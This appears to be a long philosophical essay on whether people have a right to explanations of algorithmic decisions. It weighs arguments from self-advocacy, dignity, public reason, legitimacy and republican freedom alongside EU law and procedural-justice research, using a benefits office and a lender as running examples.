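Informed self-advocacy is the ability to present one's interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them under the institution's rules. It consists of the abilities to influence the rules, to plan, and to have mistakes and unfair decisions corrected. An applicant for housing benefit might try to influence the rules by telling the council that the savings limit is unfair to people putting money aside for a funeral. To plan, she needs to know how far her savings must fall before she qualifies. Vredenburgh calls the third ability "accountability", a narrower use of the word than Bovens's.

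These abilities matter in a hierarchy because the people at the top set the rules and have discretion in applying them but know little about the lives of the people below, who know little about the rules. Vredenburgh accepts that hierarchies are useful and that not every difference in power justifies the burden of providing explanations. The interest becomes weighty when people cannot realistically avoid an institution, either because it can coerce them or because it distributes something that justice requires them to have a fair chance of getting. Private lenders can fall into the second category. A rejected suitor or a baker who loses a customer has no such complaint.

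A case in Washington, D.C. shows the threat to self-advocacy. In 2009 the city introduced IMPACT, a model for evaluating teachers, and used it to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could not find anyone to explain why the city had fired them. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

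Most people need an explanation to contest a decision, even if evidence of unfairness is sometimes enough. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that score, although no employer had explained anything. Vredenburgh argues that most people in Behm's position would not have known that the score was suspicious. To contest the decision, they would need to know why the employer thinks a given trait is relevant to the job.

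She therefore thinks decision-makers owe two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it, or for applying it in this case, and helps people object. A causal explanation describes what generally produces the outcome the rule rewards, such as loan repayment, and helps people plan. Neither requires decision-makers to reconstruct everything that happened inside the model.

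This restraint matters for the fourth premise. A full technical explanation would be useless to most applicants, a very simple one might leave out what they need, and one written for each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes describing the rules at a high level and providing free experts to help people use them. Engineers can often approximate a complex model with a simpler one and test whether the two agree on new cases. A general description can also be enough to expose an error. An Australian system for detecting benefit overpayments assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year, so it wrongly demanded money from seasonal workers. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct their debts without knowing exactly how the system had handled their files.

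The free experts would do some of what caseworkers used to do. When Indiana tried automating its welfare decisions, applicants received notices citing "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature or document was missing. Suppose the benefits office refuses 3,000 people a year and 300 of them spend half an hour with an adviser. That would take 150 hours, while explaining all 10,000 decisions individually would take 5,000.

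The right is therefore more modest than its name suggests, but where the stakes are high and an institution distributes harms or entitlements, Vredenburgh would still rule out procedures that give people no opportunity to understand how to meet the rules. Housing benefit is an entitlement, so the office could not use a model that nobody could explain even in outline, however accurate it was. She allows more abstract explanations where an institution distributes benefits that nobody is individually entitled to, such as jobs.

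### Whether a person or a machine decides

Vredenburgh's main example of an opaque institution is the court in Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*. The court uses no computers, and its officers arrest Josef K. without knowing the charge. Other philosophers have argued explicitly that the right to an explanation is the same whether a human or a machine decides.

Their first reason is that no decision is purely automated, because people choose the training data and the thresholds and put the system in charge. They also point out that automation is not objectionable in itself, since most of us happily let software choose songs and routes. A human decision can also be just as bad. If an overworked doctor telephones a patient, announces that he needs heart surgery and hangs up, the patient has the same complaint as he would if a program had sent him the diagnosis. These philosophers think the right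 protects a person's ability to form and act on his own reasons, which he cannot do without understanding the important decisions that others make about him.

If they are right, the benefits office still owes people explanations when a caseworker signs each letter, and it owed them the same explanations when caseworkers decided everything by hand. Automation makes this duty more urgent only because it makes opaque decisions more common. The European worry that Kaminski describes, that a machine treats people as objects, is separate because addressing it requires a human decision-maker rather than a better explanation.

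### Are individual explanations necessary?

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases there is no such right. They consider several versions of it, including a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, and conclude that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

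Suppose the benefits office wrongly refuses 20 people a year, and an automatic recheck catches 19 of them. Explaining all 3,000 refusals would then help to correct only the one remaining mistake. The council could probably do more for applicants by improving the recheck.

A right to explanations may be justified even though such cases are rare, because rights often protect many people who turn out not to need them. Courts give every defendant a trial, including those a hastier procedure would also have convicted correctly, because nobody can tell in advance which defendants it would get wrong. But a trial protects people from prison, and an expensive safeguard is harder to justify when it protects against a loss of £1,500. The explanations Vredenburgh proposes are fairly cheap, which helps her case.

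The objection that explanations are superfluous is stronger for a benefits office than for a lender. If the council publishes the savings limit, an applicant can work out why the office refused her and how she could qualify. A refused borrower usually cannot, because only the lender knows its criteria. But if the benefit has 30 conditions, the benefits applicant may not know which one she failed, and then she cannot tell whether the office has the right figure for her savings.

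Karlan and Kugelberg also object that supporters of the right demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar decisions elsewhere in social and scientific policy. For example, a family may lose its home because a central bank raises interest rates, but nobody expects the bank to justify its decision to them. One reply is that the bank did not make a decision about that family. American constitutional law draws a similar line. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Denver had to hear individual owners before charging them for paving their street. In 1915 it held that Colorado could raise the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40% without hearing each owner. The distinction makes sense because an owner may know facts about her own plot that officials have missed, but she has no special knowledge of property values across the city.

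Taylor (2023) raises a different worry in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, arguing that the usual motives for wanting explanations require something difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems. Taylor recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. *An Uninterpretable Right* similarly calls rights to explanation reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning do not match. This is a serious objection to asking a model for its reasons, but it has less force against asking the manager why he adopted the model and which rule justifies a refusal. Judging by outcomes would also leave a correctly refused applicant with nothing to ask about, when the dispute is over whether that applicant is owed an explanation.

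### Explanation and accuracy

Even when an explanation is possible, requiring one may make decisions worse. In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz start from Vredenburgh's idea that people have an interest in self-advocacy. They argue that an explanation serves this interest only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it. Both requirements, they argue, conflict with accuracy in "open-ended" environments, where decision-makers cannot set the right criteria in advance and have to discover them. An experienced loan officer, for example, may recognise a bad risk from many small signs that she could not list. If her employer insisted on reasons that an outsider could check, she would have to rely on the signs she could put into words, and might make worse decisions. Cordasco and Véliz find a similar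 trade-off in AI systems.

They conclude that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to substantial explanations, because such a right would systematically make decisions worse. Where people do have a claim to a substantial explanation, it is based on legality, fairness or trust.

This objection hardly applies to the benefits office, where legislators have already set the criteria. If the office cannot trace a model's refusal to one of those criteria, it has not shown that the refusal is lawful. The objection applies more to the lender, which is trying to predict who will repay. But even there, a less accurate model can leave fewer people wrongly refused if its explanations help them challenge the decision. Suppose an opaque model wrongly refuses 200 people a year, none of whom can challenge the decision successfully, and an explainable model wrongly refuses 300. If explanations enable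 40% of the 300 to get the decision reversed, 180 remain wrongly refused. Under these assumptions, the explainable model does better if more than a third of the 300 succeed, and worse if hardly anyone challenges a refusal.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) proposes another solution, which is to avoid systems that leave people merely checking the output. If people make the decision and use AI in a supporting role, they can explain the decision even when they cannot explain the system. This would suit a lender that gave its officers time to think, but would be less convincing at an office where caseworkers have two minutes for each file.

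### Correct reasons and actual reasons

Suppose the model uses an applicant's postcode and type of work to predict that she is ineligible, and the prediction is right because she has more savings than the rules allow. A technical explanation would tell her about the postcode, which is no use to her. She wants to be told that her savings are too high.

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues for legal justification over technical explanation in credit scoring. A common type of explanation tool assigns each input a weight, so a borrower might learn that being 55 contributed 40% towards his rejection. Górski argues that this information often obscures the rationale for the decision and lets a lender comply with the law on paper only. He compares the problem to the distinction in the philosophy of science between how a scientist arrived at a theory and what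 justifies it.

Some philosophers go further and hold that if a decision-maker can show why a decision is correct, nobody has any reason left to want to know how the algorithm works. They consider a possible objection, in which a lender tells a Black applicant that his credit score of 680 is below its threshold of 720. This justification is reasonable taken alone, but the lender rejects similar white applicants only below 660. They answer that auditors should compare the justifications across many cases, which would reveal the double standard, while reading the algorithm might not reveal it. They add that when people make decisions unaided, we check whether their stated reasons are sound and consistent and do not try to read their minds.

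This answer shows how to detect unfairness in the system as a whole, but the Black applicant has only his own letter, so he would have to rely on the auditors. It also leaves out honesty. A caseworker might refuse a woman out of spite, then find in her file that her savings were over the limit anyway. The refusal is correct and the letter about her savings is true, yet she would be right to feel insulted if she learned of the spite. Someone who gives a reason for a decision normally implies that he acted on it. The office can avoid this deception by having a caseworker check the savings rule and making the refusal depend on that check. The woman then gets the reason that decided her case, and how the model came to flag it matters much less.

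### An interest is at stake, so is this about harm?

Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation is an argument from harm on Feinberg's definition, because withholding explanations sets back people's interest in informed self-advocacy. But she follows Scanlon in asking whether each person could reasonably reject an arrangement, rather than adding up losses across people, so the right still holds when errors become rare.

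Only parts of the argument apply when the lack of an explanation harms no one. If the office makes no mistakes, nobody needs an explanation to get one corrected. Applicants still need explanations to plan, because someone who does not know the savings limit cannot decide sensibly whether to pay off a debt before she reapplies. But if she loses a month's benefit because she did not know the limit, the case is no longer harmless. The interest in influencing the rules still applies, since people can object to a rule that the office applies perfectly. But everyone who lives under the rule shares that interest, so it supports an explanation to the whole political community at least as much as a letter to one applicant.

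Now suppose that the woman is about to emigrate. She will never apply again, has no wish to change the rules and knows that the model is always right, but she asks the office why it refused her. Her own interest in self-advocacy gives the office almost no reason to answer, although a rule that covers everyone would still include her. The dignitary view gives a more direct reason. She knows that the decision is correct but not why. The office has that information, it is about her, and a clerk could explain it in one sentence. If he refuses, he treats her understanding of her own affairs as less important than a moment of his time.

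Respect for the person affected by a decision gives the clerk a reason to answer her question, but a weak one. If finding the answer took three days, he could decline without disrespect, provided that he said so. A sceptic could also object that she is merely curious and that nobody has a duty to satisfy curiosity. That objection seems wrong where the office has exercised power over her, but the argument from dignity would not persuade someone who lacks that intuition.

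### Do people value reasons apart from results?

Psychologists have tested whether people care about procedure for its own sake. In an experiment published in 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave 179 students a target for a work task. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it could no longer change the target, and some not at all. The students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest. But those who spoke afterwards still rated it as fairer than those who had no say, so the hope of a better result cannot fully explain why being heard made the procedure seem fairer.

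Tom Tyler found something similar outside the laboratory. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 residents of Chicago about the police and courts, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People's views of the authorities' legitimacy depended more on whether they thought the authorities had treated them fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted. Lind and Tyler had already suggested in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988) that fair treatment matters to people because they take the way an authority treats them as a sign of their standing in the group. This is close to what the dignitary tradition would predict.

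Reuben Binns and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, showed people hypothetical algorithmic decisions, such as loan refusals, with different styles of explanation. Participants raised concerns about arbitrariness and indignity, but the style of explanation affected how just they thought a decision was mainly when they could compare several styles. Min Kyung Lee (2018), in *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions*, told participants that either a manager or an algorithm had made a decision at work. Participants thought the two equally fair for scheduling shifts, but the algorithm less fair for hiring and evaluating staff. Many people therefore care whether a person or an algorithm decides, even if some philosophers are right that the duty to explain is the same in both cases.

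Decision-makers may not want explanations. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) reports an experiment by Alex Chan in which participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions to decide on real loans of $10,000. According to Harvard's D3 institute, they avoided explanations that might confront them with discrimination and their own pursuit of profit. Their incentives affected how much they avoided explanations, but this effect almost vanished when the explanations contained arbitrary details instead of demographic ones. In a second experiment, about accuracy alone, participants' willingness to pay for an explanation fell by 25.6% after they received private information that made the explanation more useful, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*. A lender that is not required to obtain explanations may therefore never learn the reasons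 its applicants want to hear.

These findings cannot show what anyone owes to applicants. People can value things they have no right to, such as a friendly tone, and those used to contempt may be content with less than they are owed. An office could even exploit the effect that Lind and his colleagues found by inviting comments it meant to ignore. But the findings do support Vredenburgh's factual premise that the interest in being heard is widespread. They also bear on what counts as disrespect. If most people take an unexplained refusal as a sign that they do not matter, an official who knows this and still gives no explanation cannot easily claim that he meant no disrespect.

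### What EU law provides

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this broadly in 2023, ruling that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

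In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on a case in which an Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), requires the firm to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of his data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but telling him how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate. A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the protected information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The words "actually applied" suggest that the Court would not accept a justification the firm thought of afterwards, even a sound one.

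Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It also covers decisions that are only partly automated, so it would still apply if a caseworker signed the decision. The right exists only where other EU law does not already provide it, and Górski concludes that rules on consumer credit displace it for credit scoring.

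It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) says the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the rules on high-risk systems in Annex III, the list Article 86 refers to, apply from 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the amendments did not change the dates of obligations they do not specifically address. An applicant could therefore argue that the right already exists, but an office could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk until the postponed classification rules apply.

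Supporters mostly defend these rights as a means to other ends. The consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations let people detect errors, complain and deter companies from using unfair criteria. But Article 86 requires applicants only to consider that a decision has adversely affected their health, safety or fundamental rights, not to show that it was wrong. Someone refused by a flawless model could therefore still ask for an explanation.

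## Legitimate power and public justification

One tradition in political philosophy holds that power over other people always needs a justification, because people are free and equal and nobody is naturally entitled to rule others. Whoever holds power must not only use it well but also have a right to it, stay within its limits and face challenge from the people subject to it. For example, an applicant refused benefits may get a clear explanation about her savings and still wonder who gave the office the right to decide, and within what limits. On this view, accountability is part of what makes power acceptable, as well as a way of improving how people use it.

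### Grounds that everyone could accept

If an actor has to justify its conduct, someone has to decide which justifications are good enough. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) imagines a bank whose scoring system turns down a loan application. The bank might appeal to its model's past successes, the science behind a psychometric test, or even divine providence, and the customer might reject all three.

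Disputes like this are hard to avoid because anyone who uses an algorithmic system takes a position on contested questions. Some of these questions concern facts and evidence, such as whether it matters that a model cannot tell a cause from a correlation. Others are moral, such as whether it is fair to judge one person by the behaviour of others. An engineer who adjusts a model to prevent discrimination has to write a definition of fairness into the mathematics, and people disagree about which definition is right.

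Accountability would be a formality if the bank's standards always prevailed, but if the customer's always did, anyone with sufficiently unusual views could block even the most accurate and responsible system. Binns's solution is public reason, an idea with roots in Rousseau and Kant that Rawls and Habermas revived. It requires people to justify the rules they impose on one another by principles that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook. A true belief may still fail this test. In an example from the philosopher David Estlund, even if the Pope had a direct line to God, a state would not be entitled to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

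Suppose the benefits office uses its model to find applicants who live with an undeclared partner, because the rules assess couples on their joint income. The manager could say that the model helps the office apply a published rule equally to everyone, and more accurately than caseworkers did. An applicant who dislikes the rule could still recognise these as proper grounds. The manager could not justify the decision by saying that unmarried couples deserve less help because living together is sinful. If the model treats high electricity use as a sign of a second resident, he would need evidence of the connection that citizens generally could accept. If he could say only that a neural network had produced the result, Binns thinks his justification might fail by default.

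Public reason also limits what people can legitimately complain about. In one of Binns's examples, landlords have long favoured tenants of a particular religion, and engineers remove that bias from the data behind a tenant-scoring system. A tenant who used to benefit from the bias now finds it harder to get a flat, but has no complaint that others have to accept.

One might object that legislators have already justified the benefit rules, so the office need not justify them again. Binns replies that legislators cannot foresee everything a system will do, and that having to explain the system forces an office to spell out its goals and the limits on them. On both replies, accountability is valuable because it helps to enforce the law, so they would have little force if everyone already knew that the office followed the law perfectly.

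Even in the harmless case, people can disagree about whether a model makes errors. A woman's boyfriend might sleep at her flat four nights a week, and the rules might not settle whether that makes them a couple. The office treats them as a couple and records a correct decision, while she thinks it has made a mistake. The office would have to justify its reading of the rule before it could call its model flawless. If the rules left no room for interpretation, Binns's argument would cover less, though citizens could still dispute the rules and the data the office uses to apply them.

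### From power to explanation

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, begins by defining power as one-way control, in which some people can shape the prospects, options and attitudes of others who cannot do the same to them. Algorithmic systems concentrate this power. Courts in several parts of the United States use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, when deciding whether to detain them before trial. In the past, an individual could influence such decisions across so many courts only by changing the law. The head of the company that makes COMPAS could do so by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

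Such power can do good, but it is in tension with freedom and equality, so Lazar judges it by three standards. The first is whether it serves justified aims. The second, procedural legitimacy, concerns how people exercise it. They must stay within a defined area, follow rules that everyone knows in advance, treat like cases alike and be open to challenge and removal. The third, proper authority, concerns who exercises it. For Lazar, people have this authority when those subject to the power authorise them, usually through a democratic process. Power has to meet all three standards, although an emergency may override the second and third.

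Lazar next argues that nobody can meet the second and third standards in secret. He imagines a state that uses its power for good ends, but whose citizens can never find out whether it follows proper procedures or has proper authority. He thinks such a state is, almost by definition, not legitimate. Its citizens cannot hold officials to rules if they cannot tell when officials break them. Nor are they the officials' equals, since officials have power over them and they have no effective power over officials. Their authorisation is also doubtful, as consent would be, because they do not know what they have agreed to and cannot judge when to withdraw their agreement.

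A smaller example shows why authority in particular has to be public. A town's computer picks 1,000 residents at random to be litter constables, notifies only them and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up a wrapper that somebody else dropped. She was appointed but cannot prove it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority.

The last step in the argument is that publicity requires explanation. When officials exercise power through a model, citizens can check that power only if the officials can explain which rules the model applies, what data it learned from, whether a trivial change in someone's file would have reversed the result, and who approved its use. Lazar therefore holds that powerful people must be able to give explanations that let a reasonably competent citizen determine whether they are acting legitimately and with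 authority.

This duty differs from an individual's right to an explanation because the office owes it mainly to the political community. The office does not have to explain all 10,000 decisions, as long as it could explain them if asked. It would mostly fulfil this duty by publishing an account of the model and keeping records that trace each decision back through the manager and the council to the law. If publishing some detail would help people cheat, the office could explain it in confidence to elected representatives, as Lazar proposes for military uses of AI.

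Most of the argument applies in the harmless case, because a model can make correct decisions even if nobody with authority chose its goals or allowed it to search bank records. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* draws the same distinction by imagining an AI that performs every task perfectly once people have set its goals, but has no right to set them. One part of Lazar's argument does depend on harm. He says that people who do not know how officials reach decisions must assume a substantial risk that the decisions are unreliable, and the harmless case has no such risk.

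Lazar also claims that people who cannot tell whether others are treating them as equals do not have equality. This seems too strong. A woman whose employer keeps salaries secret may have the same pay as her male colleagues without knowing it. Lazar answers that social relations, unlike salaries, consist partly in how people understand them. That is plausible for citizens and officials if their equality consists in the citizens' ability to hold the officials to account. But someone who doubts that accountability matters for its own sake could also reject that idea of equality.

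### The kindly master

Philip Pettit objects to unchecked power because it reduces freedom, which the republican tradition he belongs to understands as not living at another's mercy. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies his theory to algorithms and quotes his definition of domination, under which one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere "with impunity and at will" in choices the other is in a position to make. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him but could start whenever his mood changed. Pettit says that freedom requires both open doors and the absence of a doorkeeper who could close them with little or no penalty.

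Pettit calls the remedy antipower, a power that weaker people hold over those who could interfere with them. The ability to hold someone to account is one kind of antipower. A master who had to answer to the slave before an independent court, and could lose there, would no longer be a master in the full sense, even if his behaviour did not change.

Hamilton looks for domination in digital advertising and social media. In one of his examples, a man shops online for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that adverts on the couple's other devices don't spoil the surprise. Nothing has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to suit a system he has no control over. The stakes are larger when platforms influence elections, and Hamilton argues that national governments struggle to hold multinational companies to account for this.

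Automation can also reduce domination. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion and do not get hungry or proud. At the benefits office, an applicant would no longer have to flatter a caseworker who might refuse her out of spite. But Sparks and Jayaram add that citizens must have equal influence over the people behind the system, or the system may transmit its creators' will. Without that influence, the caseworker's discretion would pass to the manager who chooses the model.

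A sceptic may say that domination is bad only because people with unchecked power tend to abuse it. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, whom Hamilton names as critics of the republican view, defend the idea that freedom is the absence of interference. They argue that this already explains what is wrong with the slave's position, because likely interference also reduces freedom. Few masters stay kind, and a slave who must keep his master happy has already lost some options. If Carter and Kramer are right, accountability protects people from probable interference, and the republican argument is close to the argument from harm.

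We can separate the two ideas by imagining two offices with the same flawless model. In one, the manager could switch to a harsher model whenever he liked, but everybody knows he never will. In the other, a tribunal would stop him. Applicants get the same decisions at both offices and run no risk at either, so a harm minimiser has no reason to prefer the second. Pettit does have a reason, because applicants at the first office depend on the manager's goodwill for something that is theirs by right.

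There does seem to be a difference, but the example of the kindly master exaggerates it, because anyone who pictures a slave also pictures what masters have usually done. Moreover, a mere capacity to interfere cannot be enough for domination. Any dozen neighbours could gang up on the household next door, and no institution can take that capacity away. The law can only penalise its use and make it unlikely. The more republicans rely on interference being unlikely, the closer their theory comes to Carter and Kramer's. The remaining concern is whether people have the standing to insist on their due or must hope for it. That concern is a good reason to have a tribunal that applicants can use, even if few ever do, but a poor reason to audit a model every year when everyone knows it is flawless.

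### Is good government enough?

The philosopher Richard Arneson rejects the starting point that all these arguments share. In a 2003 article, he defended a purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy, on which nobody has a right to a share of political power for its own sake. On his view, the best form of government is the one that produces the best results, including respect for people's other rights. A flawless benefits office that answered to nobody would therefore hold legitimate power if it did better than any alternative.

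Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, reply that good results do not settle who is entitled to decide. They imagine an excellent investor whose friend spends impulsively and is drawn to risky schemes. The investor would manage the friend's money fairly and better than the friend does, but has no right to take it over. Results can still justify a particular use of illegitimate power. South Africa's apartheid regime was right to enforce the law against murder, although it had no right to rule.

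The comparison with the friend is of limited help. The friend has a prior right to control his own money, so anyone who takes control of it displaces him. Nobody has a prior right to set the savings limit for housing benefit, and somebody has to set it for everyone. Arneson could agree that people are entitled to run their own lives but deny that this entitles them to a share in running other people's.

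Lazar says that citizens have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator, simply because he is a dictator. This makes the disagreement clear but would not persuade anyone who shares Arneson's view. Lazar adds that illegitimate power is unlikely to be used wisely for long, which Arneson can accept as an instrumental reason for accountability. The two would therefore agree on much of what to do in any real government.

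A related objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. A patient, for example, would choose a poorly understood treatment that worked over a well-understood one that worked less well. Lazar answers that medicine is special because doctors can test treatments in trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. An office that predicts people's behaviour often lacks all three advantages. But the flawless office has the first, since everybody knows its decisions are correct, so in that case Lazar has to rely more on equality and self-government. He explains the value of self-government by comparing a woman who bases every decision on her horoscope, and happens to prosper, with another who makes the same choices because she understands them. The second governs her own life more fully, and Lazar thinks a community is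 likewise more self-governing when it understands why its officials act as they do.

### What public reason can settle

Even someone who accepts that power needs public justification may doubt that public reason can provide it for algorithms. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that Rawls designed public reason for constitutional essentials, such as basic rights and the roles of the main institutions. Citizens share enough principles to settle most questions about these. Questions about algorithms are usually more detailed. For example, courts that use predictions of reoffending have to decide how many people who would not have reoffended they may lock up to prevent one crime. The answer depends on disputed views about public safety and what prison does to jobs and families.

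The benefits office has a similar problem. Suppose the strict setting on its fraud check wrongly refuses 200 people a year and wrongly pays 50, while the lenient setting wrongly refuses 100 and wrongly pays 300. The lenient setting prevents 100 wrongful refusals but adds 250 wrongful payments. Reasonable citizens all care about fair treatment and about public money, but neither principle determines whether preventing one wrongful refusal is worth two and a half wrongful payments.

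Stone and Mittelstadt also find consent unsuitable where much is at stake, because people often do not know that a system is judging them and cannot simply go without housing or bail. Democratic authorisation seems more promising to them because it gives citizens equal influence even when they cannot agree. Elected bodies would not have to make technical choices. They already license insurers and limit what they may do, without setting anyone's premium. In the same way, the council could vote on how to balance the two kinds of error and leave engineers to adjust the model. Rich citizens have more influence than poor ones in any actual democracy, so Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree.

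This proposal preserves much of what Binns wanted. Citizens who disagree about the two settings could still accept a fair vote as a way to choose between them. The manager could then tell an applicant that the council had chosen the strict setting by a procedure the applicant had reason to accept, and that the setting left her basic rights intact.

Karlan and Kugelberg reject a right to explanation based on public reason, as well as a right to an explanation of an entire automated system. They raise the same objections as they do to the individual version. One of these, that explanations are superfluous, has some force in the case of the flawless office. If the council has published the savings limit and the model always applies it correctly, citizens can judge the rule without knowing how the model works. But they still wouldn't know who approved the model or what data it uses. Lazar would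 reject the idea that explanation is one of several ways to secure legitimacy, because he thinks being able to check on power is part of legitimacy.

Benton, in *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, worries instead that the principles a society shares may themselves be discriminatory. She would therefore audit the moral assumptions of the societies that build and use algorithms. If nearly everyone in a town believed that mothers should not work, an office there could appeal to common values to defend a model that penalised working mothers. A follower of Rawls can reply that the test is what people could accept as free and equal citizens, which may differ from what they believe. But the officials who apply the test are likely to share the town's beliefs.

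Public reason can also work against people who complain about algorithms. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a bank whose model refuses more applicants from an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, all of which reflect past discrimination. The paper argues that people who publicly call the model biased are trying to impose a demand on the bank, so they need grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. By this standard, complaints that rest on disputed egalitarian theories of justice do not qualify, and the least demanding reasonable view prevails.

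Binns would require the bank to justify its model, whereas under this argument the protesters would have to justify their complaint. Holding both to the same requirement seems wrong, because protesters cannot refuse anyone a loan. The argument is stronger against a regulator who wants to fine the bank, but even then it applies mainly to demands that the bank change its model. The regulator could ask the bank for an account of the model without first assuming that the model is unjust.

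### Dependence on experts

Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that explanations can make the people who receive them more dependent, though supporters of explanation usually assume that they give those people power. One popular kind of explanation tells people what would have changed the result. Suppose a child-protection agency told a mother that its model would rate her child as safer if she moved house and had treatment for her mental health. She would hardly dare refuse, and she could not examine the reasoning behind the advice. The explanation would give her a way to keep her child, but it would also give the state more control over how she lives.

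Publishing technical details creates a different kind of dependence, because most people need an expert to interpret a list of variables and weights, and the expert may work for the company that built the system. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was unusually open about a tool that scores the risk of harm to children. Researchers who studied the tool disagreed about whether it treated racial groups fairly. According to Pamuk, the county lacked a public forum in which officials justified their goals and choices to the families most affected.

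Pamuk distinguishes five things that officials could justify. Applied to the benefits office, they are:

| What the office justifies | A question it would answer |
|---|---|
| The individual decision | Why did this woman not qualify? |
| The decision rule | Does the model treat similar applicants alike? |
| The goal | Why does the model aim to reduce fraud and not wrongful refusals? |
| The training | How well did the engineers train the model to meet that goal? |
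| The effects on society | Have part-time workers lost out to full-time ones? |

Most explanations cover the first two. Pamuk wants officials to concentrate on the other three by giving what she calls a system-level justification. Officials would defend the whole system, in ordinary language and by political standards, in places such as legislative hearings where people can argue back and demand changes.

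Her best example is the formula that gave British school-leavers their A-level grades in 2020, after the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic. It relied on each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered the biggest reductions. Telling one of them how to get a better grade would not have revealed this pattern. But the government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years, so people could see how its choices had produced the pattern. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant left their posts.

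Pamuk argues that the formula passed Lazar's tests, since ministers had authorised it, it followed rules and it broke no discrimination law. She thinks Lazar offers only what Waldron calls forensic accountability, which judges conduct by existing standards, and that citizens should be able to set those standards themselves. She makes a similar complaint about Binns, that if philosophers can work out in advance what every reasonable person would accept, actual citizens have little left to decide.

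Lazar can fairly reply to the A-level example that legitimacy is only part of his test, and that a policy with unjustified aims or effects fails the rest. The example therefore shows that a legitimate system can be unjust, which he never denied. Pamuk's criticism of Binns is stronger, although giving the council a vote on the balance of errors would partly answer it.

Pamuk's own proposal also depends on experts, because someone still has to work out whether part-time workers have lost out. But the experts would supply facts for a public argument about values and would no longer settle those values themselves. She accepts that the proposal works only if the public pays attention and can sanction officials.

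Public anger is an unreliable test of legitimacy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends that rules for AI come from institutions people already recognise, use terms they can follow, and include an accessible way to challenge decisions. These measures should help people accept a system, but Stone and Mittelstadt warn that a system can have acceptance without legitimacy, or the reverse. Volkswagen had an excellent reputation until its emissions misconduct became public, and people are slow to question systems they use every day.

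### Does the argument reach private companies?

Lazar distinguishes three ways a community can authorise power. A benefits office, for example, acts in the community's name. Some companies act on its behalf, doing work that a public authority could have done. For instance, governments rely on online platforms to enforce copyright, and the platforms remove too much because they want to avoid liability. Lazar says the platforms are in effect rewriting copyright law without authority. Other companies, like most businesses, act only with the community's permission. Lazar applies his standards about equally to the first two groups. A company in the third group must be able to show that it has permission to operate, but it may not have to meet the standards of procedural legitimacy.

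The private lender with a flawless model seems to belong to the third group. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that lenders may already be legitimate because the law lets them set loan conditions. Binns thinks companies may face looser standards than governments, although people often expect them to give publicly acceptable reasons too. He notes that nobody protests when a dating service matches people by sex. An applicant could therefore ask the lender to show that it obeys the law, but these arguments give her little claim to know why it refused her.

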